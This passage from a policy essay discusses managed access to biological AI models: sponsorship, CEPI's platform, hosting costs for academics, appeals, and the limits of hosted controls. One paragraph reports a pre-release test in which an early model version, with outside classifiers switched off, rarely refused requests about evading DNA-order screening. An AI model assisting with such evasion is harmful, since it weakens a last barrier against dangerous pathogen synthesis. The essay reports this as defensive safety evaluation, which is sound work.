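Sponsorship, in which an institution vouches for an outside researcher and answers for their conduct, is meant to solve the problem of unequal access. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor a researcher as an additional sign of risk. That inference is weak, because an institution may refuse for lack of time or for fear of losing its own access over a stranger's mistake. Researchers with few professional contacts would have the most trouble finding sponsors, and a host that counted refusals against them would make their position worse.

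Feldman and colleagues also see little reason for people outside research institutions to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic agents. Their position is sensible for the few tools that might do so, but it would be much harder to defend for an ordinary protein model that a teacher or a small start-up wants to use.

CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, faces the problem on a global scale. It is building an AI platform called the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, with stricter checks for riskier tools and data. Carter and Olsen say in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that access criteria should be clear, objective and set in advance. At a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026, participants emphasised that decisions about who counts as a trusted user should depend on context, and that the bodies overseeing those decisions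 should be representative and transparent.

These aims can conflict. Requiring a biosafety committee is an objective test, but it would exclude some competent laboratories. Requiring "adequate supervision" would admit more of them, but someone would have to judge what counts as adequate. CEPI could reduce the conflict by publishing a list of acceptable evidence, such as a committee's approval or a letter from a health ministry. Technical development of the platform has only just begun, so there are no results on whether its approach is fair.

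#### The cost to academic developers

Managed access can also be unfair to the people who build the tools. Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI. Rivera says most academic groups could not afford the servers for a hosted service, and would probably get no extra money or staff to build and maintain one. These groups are also poorly placed to judge which applicants to trust.

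Academic promotion also discourages researchers from restricting access to their models. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees says that it took years to persuade them to value open-source software, and that most would still not give comparable credit for a managed release. A young researcher who restricts a model could therefore pay more, do more work and get less recognition than a colleague who uploads the weights.

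Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow suitable access procedures, and pay for new platforms where none exist. Rivera would use the US Department of Energy's national laboratories as hosts, because they already have powerful computers and experience of securing sensitive research. Either arrangement would move the cost of hosting away from the academic group. But a government host could deter some foreign users, so funders should support more than one platform.

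The closest working precedent is All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health programme that gives researchers access to genetic and medical data. Users complete training, pass an exam and agree to a code of conduct. They apply for access once, then describe each new project when they create a workspace for it. The programme also provides cloud computing, so researchers don't need powerful machines. Rivera proposes a similar "passport" for sensitive biological data. It would save approved researchers a lot of repeated paperwork but would not help everyone, because All of Us requires the user's institution to sign a contract and take responsibility for its users.

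Appeals would help people whom a host has wrongly refused. A fair process would give the applicant a written reason, a deadline and a reviewer who took no part in the first decision, though a host may have to withhold details that would help a malicious applicant improve their next application. No published trial appears to have tested sponsorship, funded hosting or appeals for biological AI. Hosts could begin to fill this gap by publishing how many applicants they refuse, from which countries and types of institution, and how often appeals succeed.

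### What the controls achieve when alternatives exist

Controls on hosted models are still useful if those models are better than open ones. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked them to predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic hosts, beat every open protein model in the comparison. Predicting one amino acid is far from designing a working protein, so the result covers only a small part of biology. But where a hosted model is ahead, its host can deny malicious users a capability they can't get from an open model, until an open model catches up.

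A host can also keep safeguards outside the model and repair weaknesses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of an OpenAI model rarely refused requests related to evading DNA-order screening when the outside classifiers were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, because the classifiers compensated for the model's weakness. The developer of a downloaded model cannot force such a repair on anyone who already has a copy.

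Inside an institution, the controls still provide accountability. If the vaccine laboratory requires staff to use registered systems for its unpublished data, anyone who puts the data into an unregistered model has broken a clear rule. The laboratory still has to discover the breach, but it can then act without proving that the person meant harm.

The controls probably work best against accidents, because the people involved are not trying to evade them. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount of advanced biological work and the number of people attempting it. Some will work in what it calls the "gray zone", which includes hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that have harmless or unclear intentions but little biosafety capacity. GovAI recommends requiring biosafety assurances for access to high-risk models and creating a central registry of accidents and near misses that covers AI-assisted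 work.

A biosafety condition could give a laboratory a strong reason to improve its training or equipment. But a laboratory that cannot afford to meet the condition may turn to an open model and continue without supervision. Hosts and funders should therefore offer help with biosafety alongside the requirement, particularly in places with few qualified inspectors.

None of the five controls can stop a capable outsider who has a downloaded model, public data and a computer. Protection then depends on the steps needed to turn a design into something physical. Rivera identifies custom DNA synthesis as the main route and recommends that suppliers keep updating their screening, because AI can produce harmful sequences that do not resemble anything on existing lists. Screening is one of the last chances to stop a dangerous design, and unlike a use class or an inference log, it does not depend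 on which model produced the design.
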